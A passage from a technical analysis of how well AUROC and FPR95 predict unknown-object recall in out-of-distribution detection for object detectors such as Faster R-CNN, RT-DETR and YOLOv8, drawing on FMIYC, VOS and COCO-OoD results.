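| Faster R-CNN, COCO near | ReAct | 58.1% | 44.1% | 18.5% | 10.8% |
| RT-DETR, COCO near | Mahalanobis | 10.8% | 23.7% | 21.1% | 22.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, OpenImages farther | LaRD | 8.6% | 4.0% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, OpenImages farther | DDU | 42.6% | 4.2% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
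| Faster R-CNN, OpenImages farther | Energy | 60.3% | 4.0% | 1.6% | 3.4% |

For the 11 scores with complete results on the ordinary Faster R-CNN and the near COCO images, the prediction is off by 2.6 percentage points on average. That is decent for a formula with two inputs, but some individual errors are large.

The error term describes what happened with DDU. It flagged about a quarter of the covered unknown objects, although its FPR95 implies that it flagged 57% of all detections. Its unknown precision was 9.4%, so more than nine in ten flagged boxes didn't match a labelled unknown object. Those boxes improved DDU's FPR95 but not its unknown recall.

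ReAct's recall is also low, but for a different reason. Its unknown precision was 86.5%, so few of the boxes it flagged were background. Precision and recall together imply that it flagged about 12 boxes per 100 unknown objects, out of at least 46 boxes. ReAct therefore flagged at most 27% of the detections, while its FPR95 implies 42%. The difference comes from the same threshold mismatch between the two sets of tables. Using 27% instead of 42% gives a predicted recall of at most 12%, close to the measured 10.8%.

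The mismatch probably also explains the energy score's result. On the farther OpenImages pictures, energy flagged about 15 boxes per 100 unknown objects and LaRD flagged about 21. Both scores ran on the same boxes, so LaRD flagged about a third more of them, but based on their FPR95 values it should have flagged more than twice as many.

### An AUROC of 97.7% with a recall of 3.4%

The same decomposition explains how Faster R-CNN could have a much better AUROC with LaRD than with GEN and still find far fewer unknown objects.

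| | LaRD | GEN |
|---|---|---|
| ID data | BDD100K | PASCAL-VOC |
| OOD images | OpenImages, farther | COCO, near |
| AUROC | 97.7% | 87.4% |
| FPR95 | 8.6% | 44.8% |
| Coverage $C$ | 4.0% | 40.4% |
| Share of covered objects flagged, $q$ | 85% | 65% |
| Unknown recall $R_U$ | 3.4% | 26.1% |

LaRD was the better monitor, flagging 85% of the unknown objects it could have flagged, compared with 65% for GEN. But GEN found more unknown objects overall because its coverage was ten times as high, which outweighed its lower $q$. Even a random score, which flags 5% of detections at the usual threshold, would have found about 2% of the unknown objects in GEN's setting. LaRD found 3.4% in its own setting, with a nearly perfect AUROC.

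The two results involve different training data and different images, so they don't show that GEN is the better OOD score. On LaRD's images, GEN's AUROC was only 79.6%, yet its unknown recall was 3.3%, almost the same as LaRD's. When only 4% of the unknown objects can be found at all, even a large improvement in the OOD score can't raise recall much.

The limit also applies to more recent methods. Lee and colleagues' method has an AUROC of 97.5% and an FPR95 of 13.9% with BDD100K as ID data and OpenImages as OOD data. It runs on the public Faster R-CNN released with the VOS benchmark, which is also the detector in FMIYC. If coverage is about the same with this method, its unknown recall can't exceed roughly 4%, and the approximation gives about 3.5%. Nobody seems to have measured the actual recall.

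### Why the detector boxes so few unknown objects

Detectors learn from images in which people have labelled only the ID classes. During training, Faster R-CNN treats candidate boxes that overlap a labelled object enough as examples of that object, and most of the rest as background. If a training photo contains an unlabelled giraffe, boxes on the giraffe serve as examples of background. The part of the network that proposes regions learns from the same labels, so it may not even propose a box around a giraffe.

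An unknown object that looks enough like an ID class can still get a box. *On the Inherent Robustness of One-Stage Object Detection against Out-of-Distribution Data* (Martinez-Seras, Del Ser and colleagues, 2024) points out that an OOD method can identify an unknown object only if the detector has wrongly predicted it as a known class. A zebra gets a box because the detector misclassifies it as a horse, while a kite usually gets no box because it doesn't resemble any PASCAL-VOC class.

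This would explain why coverage in the table falls from near to far images for every detector. Montoya and colleagues note that image classification shows the opposite pattern, with near classes harder to detect than far ones. Greater distance makes an unknown image easier for a classifier to separate from known classes. With a detector, it also makes it more likely that the unknown object gets no box at all. AUROC reflects the easier separation but leaves out the objects that get no box.

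The confidence threshold $t^*$ removes more of the unknown objects. Developers tune it on ID data, where a box on an unlabelled object counts as a false detection, so tuning favours a higher threshold.

Montoya and colleagues suspect that this filtering is the main bottleneck, because the detector has learned to ignore unknown objects and gives them low confidence. They suggest lowering $t^*$ to give the OOD method more boxes, but they didn't test this.

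### What happens when the threshold is lowered

Martinez-Seras and colleagues did vary the threshold. They trained YOLOv8 on PASCAL-VOC and tested it on two sets of COCO images in which other researchers had labelled additional unknown objects. COCO-OoD has 504 images with no known objects and 1,655 unknown ones. COCO-Mix has 897 images with 2,533 known objects and 2,658 unknown ones. They combined the detector with MSP and other output-based scores, and with their own method, FMap, which measures how far a box's features lie from clusters of ID features.

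The table shows MSP and the simplest version of FMap. The last column counts unknown objects that passed as known.

| OOD score | $t^*$ | mAP on PASCAL-VOC | $R_U$ on COCO-OoD | $P_U$ on COCO-OoD | Passed as known on COCO-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.05 | 71.9% | 29.8% | 56.5% | 123 |
| MSP | 0.001 | 72.4% | 48.3% | 20.6% | 135 |
| FMap | 0.05 | 66.2% | 12.7% | 57.8% | 368 |
| FMap | 0.01 | 63.7% | 19.7% | 44.0% | 483 |
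| FMap | 0.005 | 62.9% | 23.8% | 38.1% | 536 |

With MSP, lowering $t^*$ from 0.05 to 0.001 raised unknown recall from 29.8% to 48.3%, but precision fell from 56.5% to 20.6%. This means the system found about 306 more unknown objects and raised about 2,700 more false flags, or roughly nine for each additional object. False flags per image rose from less than one to about six. That rate might be acceptable if a person reviews the images later, but a car that brakes for each flag would be unusable.

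FMap has a different drawback. MSP let hardly any more unknown objects pass as known, probably because boxes with low confidence also tend to get low MSP scores, so it flags nearly all the new boxes. FMap relies on features, and some of the new boxes have features close enough to an ID class to pass. It therefore flagged more unknown objects but also let more pass as known, and its accuracy on known objects fell by about three points.

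COCO-Mix also provides an independent check on the identity. Dividing the number of unknown objects that passed as known by 2,658 gives nOSE, and adding unknown recall gives coverage. At $t^*=0.05$, coverage is 19.9% for MSP and 21.3% for FMap, even though MSP found about twice as many unknown objects (15.3% against 7.5%). The totals are close because the detector and its threshold determine how many unknown objects are covered, while the OOD score only determines how many of those are labelled unknown rather than known.

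At $t^*=0.001$, the same calculation for MSP gives 38.0%, of which 32.9 points are unknown recall. Lowering the threshold nearly doubled coverage, but even at this low threshold, about 62% of the unknown objects still had no well-fitting box. For this detector, the confidence threshold caused many of the misses, but the larger share must be due to boxes that were missing, badly placed or removed as duplicates.

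Martinez-Seras and colleagues also tried to find objects that the detector had not boxed. They searched the detector's high-resolution internal features for regions that stand out and added boxes around the most promising ones. With FMap at $t^*=0.05$, this raised unknown recall on COCO-OoD from 12.7% to 27.0% without changing the accuracy on known objects. Precision fell from 57.8% to 23.9%, or about five more false flags for each additional unknown object found.

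AUROC and FPR95 were not reported for any of these settings, so it isn't clear how a lower $t^*$ would affect them. Lowering $t^*$ adds boxes to both the ID and the OOD images, and the OOD threshold $\tau$ may also change. The scores could get worse while unknown recall improves.

Changing $\tau$ alone can also greatly change how many unknown objects a detector finds. In the same comparison, Faster R-CNN with VOS found 13.7% of the unknown objects on COCO-OoD when $\tau$ came from BDD100K, and 34.8% when it came from COCO-OoD itself. AUROC must be the same both times because it doesn't depend on $\tau$. The higher figure is somewhat optimistic, since a deployed system couldn't set its threshold on the unknown objects it is about to encounter.

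Changing how a detector is trained can help it find unknown objects that it would still miss with a lower threshold. ORE, the open-world detector, treats some promising unlabelled regions as unknown objects during training. Martinez-Seras and colleagues list its unknown recall on COCO-OoD as 78.2%, compared with 35.9% for an ordinary Faster R-CNN with MSP. But its precision was only 15.3%, and its mAP on PASCAL-VOC was 24.3%, about half the ordinary detector's. UnSniffer, which learns a general "objectness" score without using background boxes as negative examples, balanced these measures much better. It found 53.5% of the unknown objects with a precision of 43.3%, and its mAP was 46.4%, only about two points below the ordinary detector's.

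## When do the scores rank methods correctly, and when do they mislead?

AUROC and FPR95 usually rank OOD scores well when the detector and images stay the same, and FPR95 is the more reliable of the two. Both can mislead when the detectors or the kinds of unknown object differ. The pooled correlations of 0.56 to 0.70 combine all three kinds of comparison, so they don't show how differently AUROC and FPR95 behave in each.

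### Different OOD scores on one detector

A developer who already has a detector may want to add the OOD score that will find the most unknown objects. Montoya and colleagues don't report correlations for single detectors, but their tables include AUROC, FPR95 and unknown recall for 11 OOD scores on both Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR. The table below gives each metric's Spearman rank correlation with unknown recall in each setting, calculated from those results. A value of 1 means that the metric ranks the 11 scores in the same order as unknown recall does. The sign for FPR95 is reversed because a lower FPR95 is better.

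| OOD images | Faster R-CNN, AUROC | Faster R-CNN, FPR95 | RT-DETR, AUROC | RT-DETR, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| OpenImages, near | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| COCO, far | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| OpenImages, far | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| COCO, farther | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| OpenImages, farther | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The median rank correlation is 0.81 for AUROC and 0.92 for FPR95, well above the pooled figures. Using ranks instead of raw values doesn't explain the difference, because Pearson correlations are also stronger within a single setting. On Faster R-CNN with the near COCO images, they are 0.90 for AUROC and −0.94 for FPR95, compared with about 0.62 and −0.69 in the pooled data.

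FPR95 has a higher coefficient than AUROC in nine of the 12 settings. This makes sense because FPR95 and unknown recall each depend on a single threshold, while AUROC averages over all thresholds.

The weakest result is for Faster R-CNN on the farther OpenImages pictures. The detector boxed only about 4% of the unknown objects there, so unknown recall could not vary much between OOD scores. It ranged from 0.5% to 3.4%, and the best five scores were within 0.4 points of each other. One score, DDU, also did much worse than expected from its AUROC of 91.5%, with an unknown recall of only 1.0%. Without DDU, the coefficients rise from 0.46 to 0.57 for AUROC and from 0.62 to 0.78 for FPR95. Each coefficient is rough because there are so few scores. A standard 95% interval around 0.46 runs from about −0.19 to 0.83.

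A developer mostly cares which score ranks first. If ties count as matches, the score with the best AUROC also had the highest unknown recall in nine of the 12 settings, and so did the score with the best FPR95. Choosing by FPR95 never gave a recall more than 1.3 points below the highest, but choosing by AUROC gave one 10.8 points below it in the worst case, Faster R-CNN on the near OpenImages pictures. ReAct had the highest AUROC there (83.1%) but found only 6.1% of the unknown objects, while GEN had an AUROC of 82.8% and found 16.9%.

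These correlations are high partly because some of the 11 scores fail completely, and any sensible metric would put those last. Good scores are harder to rank. On RT-DETR with the near COCO images, ViM had half the FPR95 of MSP (10.9% against 21.7%) and a higher AUROC (96.8% against 94.2%), but it found slightly fewer unknown objects (19.6% against 20.8%). Among the five scores with the highest recall in that setting, the rank correlation drops to 0.4 for AUROC and 0.7 for FPR95. So a small lead on either metric is weak evidence that a score finds more unknown objects, even on a single detector.

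#### A decent AUROC with no unknown objects found

A method can have a higher AUROC than another and still find fewer unknown objects at its threshold. On the near COCO images, GEN on RT-DETR had an AUROC of 74.9% but an unknown recall of 0.0%. MSP on Faster R-CNN had a slightly lower AUROC, 73.8%, but found 10.2% of the unknown objects.

The rank formulas explain how this can happen. An AUROC of 74.9% means that a detection on an OOD image outscored about 25% of the ID detections on average, which is better than chance. But a detection is flagged only if it scores below the threshold that 95% of ID detections pass. GEN's FPR95 of 97.7% means that only 2.3% of the detections on OOD images fell below that threshold, compared with the 5% expected from random scores. Most of the detections on OOD images must have scored fairly low, but just above the threshold.

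A looser threshold would catch more of them, but it would also reject more than 5% of the ID detections. This problem is obvious from FPR95 but can't be seen from AUROC alone, which largely explains why the two coefficients for this setting, 0.71 and 0.96, are so far apart.

#### A reversed ranking on YOLOv8

YOLOv8 has results for only four OOD scores, too few for a useful correlation. Still, its results on the near COCO images are a reason not to trust FPR95 too much.

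| OOD score | AUROC | FPR95 | Unknown recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.2% | 64.0% | 11.0% |
| GEN | 81.3% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| LaRD | 78.6% | 76.4% | 18.8% |
| Energy | 57.0% | 95.2% | 3.0% |

AUROC and FPR95 both rank the top three methods in reverse order. Part of this reversal probably comes from FMIYC using different thresholds for its old and new metrics. Judging by FPR95, LaRD should have flagged about a third fewer boxes than MSP, but dividing recall by precision shows that it flagged over 50% more. If FMIYC had used the same thresholds for both sets of metrics, LaRD's lead in recall would probably be smaller or gone.

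### Different detectors

Holding the OOD score fixed and changing the detector gives a very different picture. The table below shows LaRD with BDD100K as ID data and the farther COCO images as OOD data. (For YOLOv8, it assumes that the row labelled "Mahalanobis" in the AUROC table is LaRD.)

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Unknown recall | nOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 96.6% | 15.8% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
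| Faster R-CNN with VOS | 96.6% | 15.8% | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| YOLOv8 | 98.2% | 7.8% | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| RT-DETR | 98.8% | 5.3% | 24.4% | 0.8% |

The AUROCs are all within 2.2 points of each other, but RT-DETR found nearly six times as many unknown objects as the ordinary Faster R-CNN. This difference comes almost entirely from coverage, which was about 25% for RT-DETR and 5% for Faster R-CNN. On every detector, LaRD flagged at least 85% of the unknown objects that had a well-fitting box.

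AUROC and FPR95 rank the better detector higher in this case, but they can rank the worse one higher when PASCAL-VOC is the ID data. On the near COCO images, RT-DETR with the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 96.6% and an FPR95 of 10.8%, far better than the 87.4% and 44.8% of Faster R-CNN with GEN. But RT-DETR found 22.8% of the unknown objects and Faster R-CNN found 26.1%. On the far COCO images, with the same scores, RT-DETR again had the higher AUROC (87.2% against 84.5%) but found fewer of the unknown objects (6.6% against 11.0%).

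#### Retraining also changes the detector

Standard results tables routinely compare different detectors. VOS and several later methods retrain the detector, so they produce different boxes. Lee and colleagues, for example, list retrained detectors beside scores that leave the detector unchanged. When they run a retrained detector themselves, they evaluate it on its own detections and with its own confidence threshold.

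We can use FMIYC to check how VOS training affects unknown recall. Each cell in the table below gives the energy score's result on the ordinary Faster R-CNN, then its result after VOS training.

| OOD images | AUROC | FPR95 | Unknown recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 86.5% → 90.0% | 45.5% → 44.6% | 24.8% → 24.6% |
| OpenImages, near | 81.5% → 84.4% | 57.9% → 60.0% | 15.2% → 12.8% |
| COCO, far | 82.3% → 89.1% | 56.2% → 44.9% | 9.9% → 11.3% |
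| OpenImages, far | 81.8% → 86.0% | 52.6% → 49.1% | 6.6% → 7.1% |
| COCO, farther | 72.4% → 84.8% | 64.4% → 49.1% | 3.0% → 4.7% |
| OpenImages, farther | 73.3% → 88.1% | 60.3% → 38.5% | 3.4% → 5.6% |

VOS training improved AUROC on all six splits but lowered unknown recall on both near splits. FPR95 tracked recall more closely, moving in the same direction on every split except the near COCO images, where both barely changed.

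The largest gain in AUROC, 14.8 points on the farther OpenImages pictures, came with a gain of 2.2 points in unknown recall, from 3.4% to 5.6%. That is a big relative improvement, but most of it came from additional boxes, a benefit that AUROC and FPR95 don't measure. Coverage rose by about half, from 4.0% to 6.2%, while the share of covered objects that the method flagged rose only from 85% to 90%.

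#### RT-DETR had seen the unknown classes before

RT-DETR's high recall on the BDD100K splits may come partly from its pre-training on COCO, whose 80 classes include many that FMIYC treats as unknown. Fine-tuning on the ID data may not have erased what the detector learned about those classes.

Some of the test images themselves may also have been in the pre-training data. The near and far COCO splits include extra images from COCO's training set, which people normally use to train detectors on COCO.

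Pre-training could help RT-DETR box more unknown objects, and it could also give the detector features that separate those objects from the ID classes. The second effect would fit the results for the Mahalanobis score, whose AUROC on the near COCO images was 96.6% with RT-DETR but only 59.8% with Faster R-CNN.

However, pre-training doesn't always increase coverage, since RT-DETR's coverage was low on the near and far COCO images. RT-DETR also differs from the other detectors in its architecture and confidence threshold. The team used a threshold of 0.25 for RT-DETR, while Lee and colleagues used 0.4006 for the BDD100K version of Faster R-CNN. The same confidence value can mean different things in two detectors, so we can't tell how much the difference in thresholds matters. Training RT-DETR on BDD100K without the COCO stage would show how much of the 24.4% comes from pre-training, but nobody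 seems to have done so.

The problem with confidence values also affects unknown recall. Ammar and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold can have a different meaning for each detector, which makes recall at a single threshold a poor basis for comparing them. This effect probably doesn't explain all of the sixfold gap on BDD100K, but it could easily explain all of a three-point gap, like the one between RT-DETR and Faster R-CNN on the near COCO images.

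### Different kinds of unknown object

Montoya and colleagues report that the methods found, on average, about 14% of the unknown objects in FMIYC's near splits, where the objects resemble a PASCAL-VOC class. In the farther splits, which are paired with BDD100K, methods using output-based or mixed scores found about 3% on average, and those using feature-based or latent-space scores found about 9%.

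AUROC and FPR95 don't show this decline. The table below gives averages over the same 11 OOD scores, calculated from the published results for the ordinary Faster R-CNN on the COCO images.

| Average over 11 OOD scores | Near | Far | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 76.2% | 73.4% | 76.4% |
| FPR95 | 72.6% | 80.7% | 63.0% |
| Unknown recall | 11.1% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| nOSE | 32.3% | 16.2% | 2.6% |

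Average AUROC is almost the same for near and farther images, although the detector found more than four times as many unknown objects in the near ones. FPR95 is best on the farther images, where unknown recall is lowest, so anyone relying on these two metrics would wrongly conclude that the system is safest there.

The fall in nOSE means that fewer unknown objects pass as a known class. Unknown recall falls as well, so the detector must be ignoring more of them. For a car, ignoring a zebra is worse than labelling it as a horse, because the mislabelled zebra still has a box showing that something is there.

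The paper's main text reports no distinct trend in AUROC and FPR95 across the families of methods, but its appendix says that unknown objects generally became easier to separate as distance increased. The results depend on the OOD score. GEN's AUROC on the COCO images fell from 87.4% (near) to 84.5% (far) and 78.8% (farther), while LaRD's fell from 73.8% to 68.6% and then rose to 96.6%. The average trend can therefore depend on which scores are included.

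#### What explains the decline in recall?

Montoya and colleagues suggest that near objects are easier to localise. The comparison between near and far images supports this fairly well, since it uses the same trained detectors on both. But the images may also differ in other ways, such as object size or the number of objects per image, and the paper doesn't control for these.

The step from far to farther is harder to interpret because the ID data also change. A dog, for example, is a known object for the PASCAL-VOC detectors but an unknown one for the BDD100K detectors. The lower recall could come from the greater distance between the images, the smaller set of classes or something else about training on street scenes. Testing several detectors with different training classes on the same unknown objects would help separate these causes.

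RT-DETR is also an exception to the pattern. With the Mahalanobis score, it found 22.8% of the unknown objects in the near COCO images, 6.6% in the far ones and 25.0% in the farther ones. It accounts for most of the apparent advantage of feature-based scores on the farther splits. Without it, their average recall there falls from about 9% to 3%, the same as for output-based and mixed scores. LaRD keeps a small lead, averaging about 5%.

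### Results on the Unknown Object Detection benchmark

A second set of results comes from researchers who set out to find unknown objects. Liang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection*, introduced the Unknown Object Detection benchmark, which consists of the COCO-OoD and COCO-Mix images that Martinez-Seras and colleagues later used for YOLOv8. Liang and colleagues chose the images by hand and had students label nearly every object in them, so that unknown precision would be meaningful. (They count 2,533 unknown and 2,658 known objects in COCO-Mix, and their per-image averages agree. Martinez-Seras and colleagues list these two numbers the other way round. Using the right one changes the coverage figures for YOLOv8 by less than one percentage point.)

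Liang and colleagues measured unknown recall and precision but not AUROC or FPR95. The table below combines their results with AUROC and FPR95 values that Lee and colleagues list for the VOS benchmark. Those values are for PASCAL-VOC as ID data and COCO images as OOD data. OW-DETR, in the last row, is an open-world detector.

| Method | AUROC, VOS benchmark | FPR95, VOS benchmark | $R_U$, COCO-OoD | $P_U$, COCO-OoD | $R_U$, COCO-Mix |
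|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 58.0% | 96.9% | 24.1% | 30.9% | 11.6% |
| MSP | 83.2% | 72.0% | 35.9% | 27.9% | 15.3% |
| Energy | 83.6% | 57.4% | 37.7% | 26.0% | 17.1% |
| VOS | 89.6% | 46.4% | 34.8% | 29.1% | 16.3% |
| OW-DETR | 55.7% | 93.1% | 38.0% | 3.0% | 16.1% |

Among the first four methods, Mahalanobis comes last on AUROC, FPR95 and unknown recall. VOS has the best AUROC by six points and the best FPR95 by 11, but it finds slightly fewer unknown objects than the energy score on both sets of images, even though the VOS threshold came from COCO-OoD.

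We should be cautious about comparing results across two separate experiments. With an FPR95 of 96.9%, the Mahalanobis score would flag only about 3% of the boxes on OOD images, which could hardly produce a recall of 24.1%, so the two teams must have used different thresholds or versions of the score. The order of the methods within each experiment is more informative than the exact values, and it suggests that a lead of several points in AUROC may not improve recall.

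Larger gains came from detectors that change which regions get a box. Liang and colleagues' UnSniffer found 40.9% of the unknown objects on COCO-Mix. *UN-DETR* (2024) lists the same recall for UnSniffer and 16.3% for VOS. RandBox, which replaces the usual region proposals with random ones, found 50.7% of the unknown objects on COCO-OoD and 25.9% on COCO-Mix in the comparison by Martinez-Seras and colleagues.

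#### OW-DETR

OW-DETR is the opposite of a method with a high AUROC and low recall. Its developers designed it to find unknown objects. During training, it treats unlabelled regions that draw a lot of the network's attention as examples of unknown objects and learns to tell them apart from the known classes. It also learns a general measure of whether a region contains an object.

On the VOS benchmark, OW-DETR does little better than chance when PASCAL-VOC is the ID data. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) lists its AUROC as 55.70% with COCO images as OOD data and 57.80% with OpenImages. With BDD100K as ID data, the AUROCs are 70.29% and 73.78%. Yet on COCO-OoD, OW-DETR found 38.0% of the unknown objects, slightly more than MSP, the energy score or VOS.

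However, OW-DETR's precision was only 3.0%. OW-DETR and the energy score each found about 625 of the 1,655 unknown objects, but OW-DETR raised roughly 40 false flags per image and the energy score between three and four. OW-DETR's low AUROC was a poor predictor of its recall, but a developer who relied on AUROC would have avoided a detector that few people could use.

The two results probably also come from different trained versions of OW-DETR. Its mAP on PASCAL-VOC is 58.3% in the first source and 42.0% in the second, although both sources seem to average over the same range of IoU thresholds. A proper test would measure AUROC, FPR95, unknown recall and unknown precision on the same trained detector and the same images, as FMIYC does for its four detectors. FMIYC doesn't include OW-DETR, ORE or UnSniffer, so its correlations may not hold for detectors built to find unknown objects.

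## Does a high AUROC show that the method recognises unknown objects?

A high AUROC does not show this on its own, even for the objects that get a box. On the VOS benchmark, all the ID detections come from one dataset and all the OOD detections from another, so a method can get a high AUROC by telling the datasets apart. For example, a score that responded only to whether an image looks like dashcam footage would separate BDD100K from COCO almost perfectly without recognising any objects. Recent checks suggest that SAFE, one of the better-known methods, gets much of its AUROC by telling the datasets apart. Most other methods seem to do this much less.

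The same problem exists in image classification. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks for ImageNet classifiers take their OOD images from other sources, which may add a difference in style that a method can exploit. Its benchmark takes unknown objects from ImageNet's validation set, where an earlier re-annotation found 2,597 images that fit none of the 1,000 classes.

### Boxes without an object

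Lee and colleagues tested whether OOD scores can separate ID images from OOD images without an object. For each detection, they placed a box of the same size at a random position in the same image where it overlapped no detection. They then computed the AUROC between these background boxes on ID images and those on OOD images. Because the boxes contain no object, the AUROC should be 50%. A higher or lower value means that the score depends on something else about the image.

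Their second check changes where the ID objects come from. They first took PASCAL-VOC detections that matched a labelled object of the predicted class, and computed the AUROC against the COCO images that serve as OOD data. Then they replaced the ID group with detections on other COCO images, matched in the same way to objects of PASCAL-VOC classes. The ID objects still belong to classes such as horse and car, but both groups now come from COCO. If a score depends on the object itself, its AUROC should hardly change.

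The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN. The middle columns show how far the background AUROC was from 50, in points, and the last column shows the change in AUROC in the second check. PLUM is Lee and colleagues' own method.

| Method | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages | Change with ID objects from COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2.2 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 5.1 | +2.1 |
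| Energy | 5.2 | 0.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | −1.2 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 8.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 4.2 | −2.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 4.4 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 26.7 | +3.4 |
| ViM | 7.3 | 17.6 | 12.7 | 25.2 | +0.1 |
| VOS | 8.9 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 13.1 | +0.1 |
| SAFE | 20.7 | 39.3 | 43.3 | 43.5 | −28.4 |
| PLUM | 5.3 | 23.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 | −0.6 |

SAFE leaves the detector unchanged and trains a small network on the layers that react most to unfamiliar inputs. With BDD100K, its AUROC on real detections is 92.0% when the OOD images come from COCO and 95.3% when they come from OpenImages. On background boxes, which contain no object, its AUROC is about 93% for both sources if its departures are upward, as seems likely. In that case, SAFE separates the datasets about as well on background boxes as on real detections.

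SAFE does just as badly on the second check. Its usual AUROC with PASCAL-VOC and COCO is 78.6%, so a fall of 28.4 points would leave it near 50%, no better than guessing. The starting value in the check may differ slightly because it uses only matched detections. No other method changed by more than 3.4 points. Wilson and colleagues' main result for SAFE used OpenImages data, where the background departures are around 40 points.

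One gap in the checks is that the background boxes avoid detections but may still contain objects. Detectors miss most unknown objects, so some of the supposedly empty boxes on OOD images must contain one. A score that recognises unknown objects would then have an AUROC different from 50 because it recognises the ones in these boxes. This could explain a few points of the difference, but hardly 43.

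Lee and colleagues ran the second check only with PASCAL-VOC and COCO, where no method except SAFE had a background departure above nine points. Mahalanobis and ViM passed it easily, but their background departures from 50 were 25 to 27 points with BDD100K and OpenImages. We don't know how they would do with those datasets if the known and unknown objects came from the same source.

### The size and position of the box

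The OOD score also depends on the size of the box and on whether the edge of the image cuts it off, although neither changes what the object is.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the effect of size with a simple example. Suppose half the boxes are small and half are large, among both ID and OOD detections. A method measures how far each box is from typical ID features. This distance averages 10 for small ID boxes and 0 for large ones, and OOD boxes of either size are 2 units farther out, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. If we compare only boxes of the same size, the OOD box is farther out 92.1% of the time. But AUROC compares every ID box with every OOD box. A small OOD box always beats a large ID box (12 against 0), and a large OOD box always loses to a small ID box (2 against 10). The four kinds of pair are equally common, so

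$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{92.1\% + 92.1\% + 100\% + 0\%}{4} \approx 71\%.$$

This also happens with real detectors. With PASCAL-VOC as ID data, Lee and colleagues tested a distance computed from the last stage of Faster R-CNN's backbone (the general image-processing part of the network). Its AUROC was 74.2% when they ranked each box among all ID boxes. When they ranked each box only among ID boxes of similar size, the AUROC rose to 91.8% and FPR95 fell from 80.2% to 40.7%. The features and the order of the boxes within each size group stayed the same, so the original distance already separated the objects quite well once box size was taken into account, despite its low AUROC.

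Conversely, contact with the image border can make a method look better than it is. With Deformable DETR trained on BDD100K, only 2.7% of ID detections touch the border, compared with 31.7% of detections on the COCO images and 33.8% on the OpenImages images. Flagging every box that touches the border, whatever it contains, would give an AUROC of about 65%. When Lee and colleagues compared boxes only with others of the same size and border contact, the AUROC of their distance fell from 95.8% to 94.8%, so the shortcut had added about one point.

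An overall threshold can also hide many false alarms, because the 5% of ID detections that fail the usual threshold may be concentrated in a few groups. On BDD100K, VOS flagged 66.8% of the ID detections in its worst group of boxes as unknown, and MSP flagged 46.0%. A car using VOS would reject about two out of three known objects in that group, and its FPR95 would not show this.

### PLUM

Lee and colleagues designed PLUM to avoid these problems. It works on a trained detector without changing it:

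1. It averages the features from the last backbone stage inside the box and scales the result to unit length. Later layers serve only to recognise the ID classes, so they have little reason to keep whatever distinguishes an unknown object.
2. It computes the Mahalanobis distance from these features to the nearest ID class, which takes into account how much ID features normally vary in each direction.
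3. It sorts boxes into eight groups, by four levels of size and whether they touch the border, and removes any remaining trend with size within each group.
4. It ranks the box among $n$ ID detections from the same group.

If $S$ is the adjusted score and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the scores of those ID detections, the final value is

$$u = \frac{1 + |\{i : r_i \le S\}|}{n+1}.$$

Flagging boxes with $u \le 0.05$ should produce false alarms on at most 5% of ID boxes in every group if the reference boxes are comparable to the detector's later boxes. In practice, the highest rate was 7.5% on PASCAL-VOC and 5.8% on BDD100K.

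PLUM had the highest AUROC on all four standard pairings among the methods that Lee and colleagues compared, none of which uses an external model. With PASCAL-VOC as ID data, its AUROC was 91.5% on COCO and 94.5% on OpenImages, and with BDD100K it was 95.1% and 97.5%. Badly placed boxes also had little effect on it. When boxes were randomly shifted to an average IoU of 0.64 with the originals, PLUM's AUROC fell by at most 0.6 points, while those of Mahalanobis and ViM fell by between 8 and 16.

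The 94.5% on OpenImages is the least convincing of these results, because PLUM's background AUROC for that pairing was 73.5%. The earliest layer that Lee and colleagues tested also reached 93.3% on this pairing, almost as high as the layer PLUM uses, even though early layers describe local patterns such as edges and textures and so shouldn't be much good at recognising unknown objects. On COCO, the same early layer reached only 80.4%, 11 points below PLUM. Something about the OpenImages pictures themselves seems to make them easy to tell from PASCAL-VOC.

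### Known and unknown objects from the same dataset

A more direct solution is to take the known and unknown objects from the same dataset. In *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023) argue that using separate datasets makes the task too easy and can produce good but misleading results. They trained Faster R-CNN on PASCAL-VOC and tested it twice, first with known objects from PASCAL-VOC and unknown ones from COCO, then with both from COCO. The Max Logit method in the table uses the largest logit as the OOD score.

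| Method | AUROC, VOC against COCO | FPR95, VOC against COCO | AUROC, both from COCO | FPR95, both from COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.5% | 74.3% | 74.1% | 81.6% |
| Energy | 77.6% | 64.3% | 76.0% | 70.1% |
| Max Logit | 77.7% | 63.9% | 76.0% | 69.6% |
| VOS | 87.5% | 49.1% | 74.4% | 81.7% |

VOS went from leading the energy score by nearly 10 points to trailing it by 1.5, and its FPR95 became the worst of the four. A small network that Caldarella and colleagues trained on real examples of known and unknown objects reached an AUROC of 89.9% when both groups came from COCO, so the task was still feasible.

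They also trained a detector on COCO and took both the known and unknown objects from OpenImages. In this test, Max Logit had an FPR95 of 93.8%, barely better than the 95% expected from random scores.

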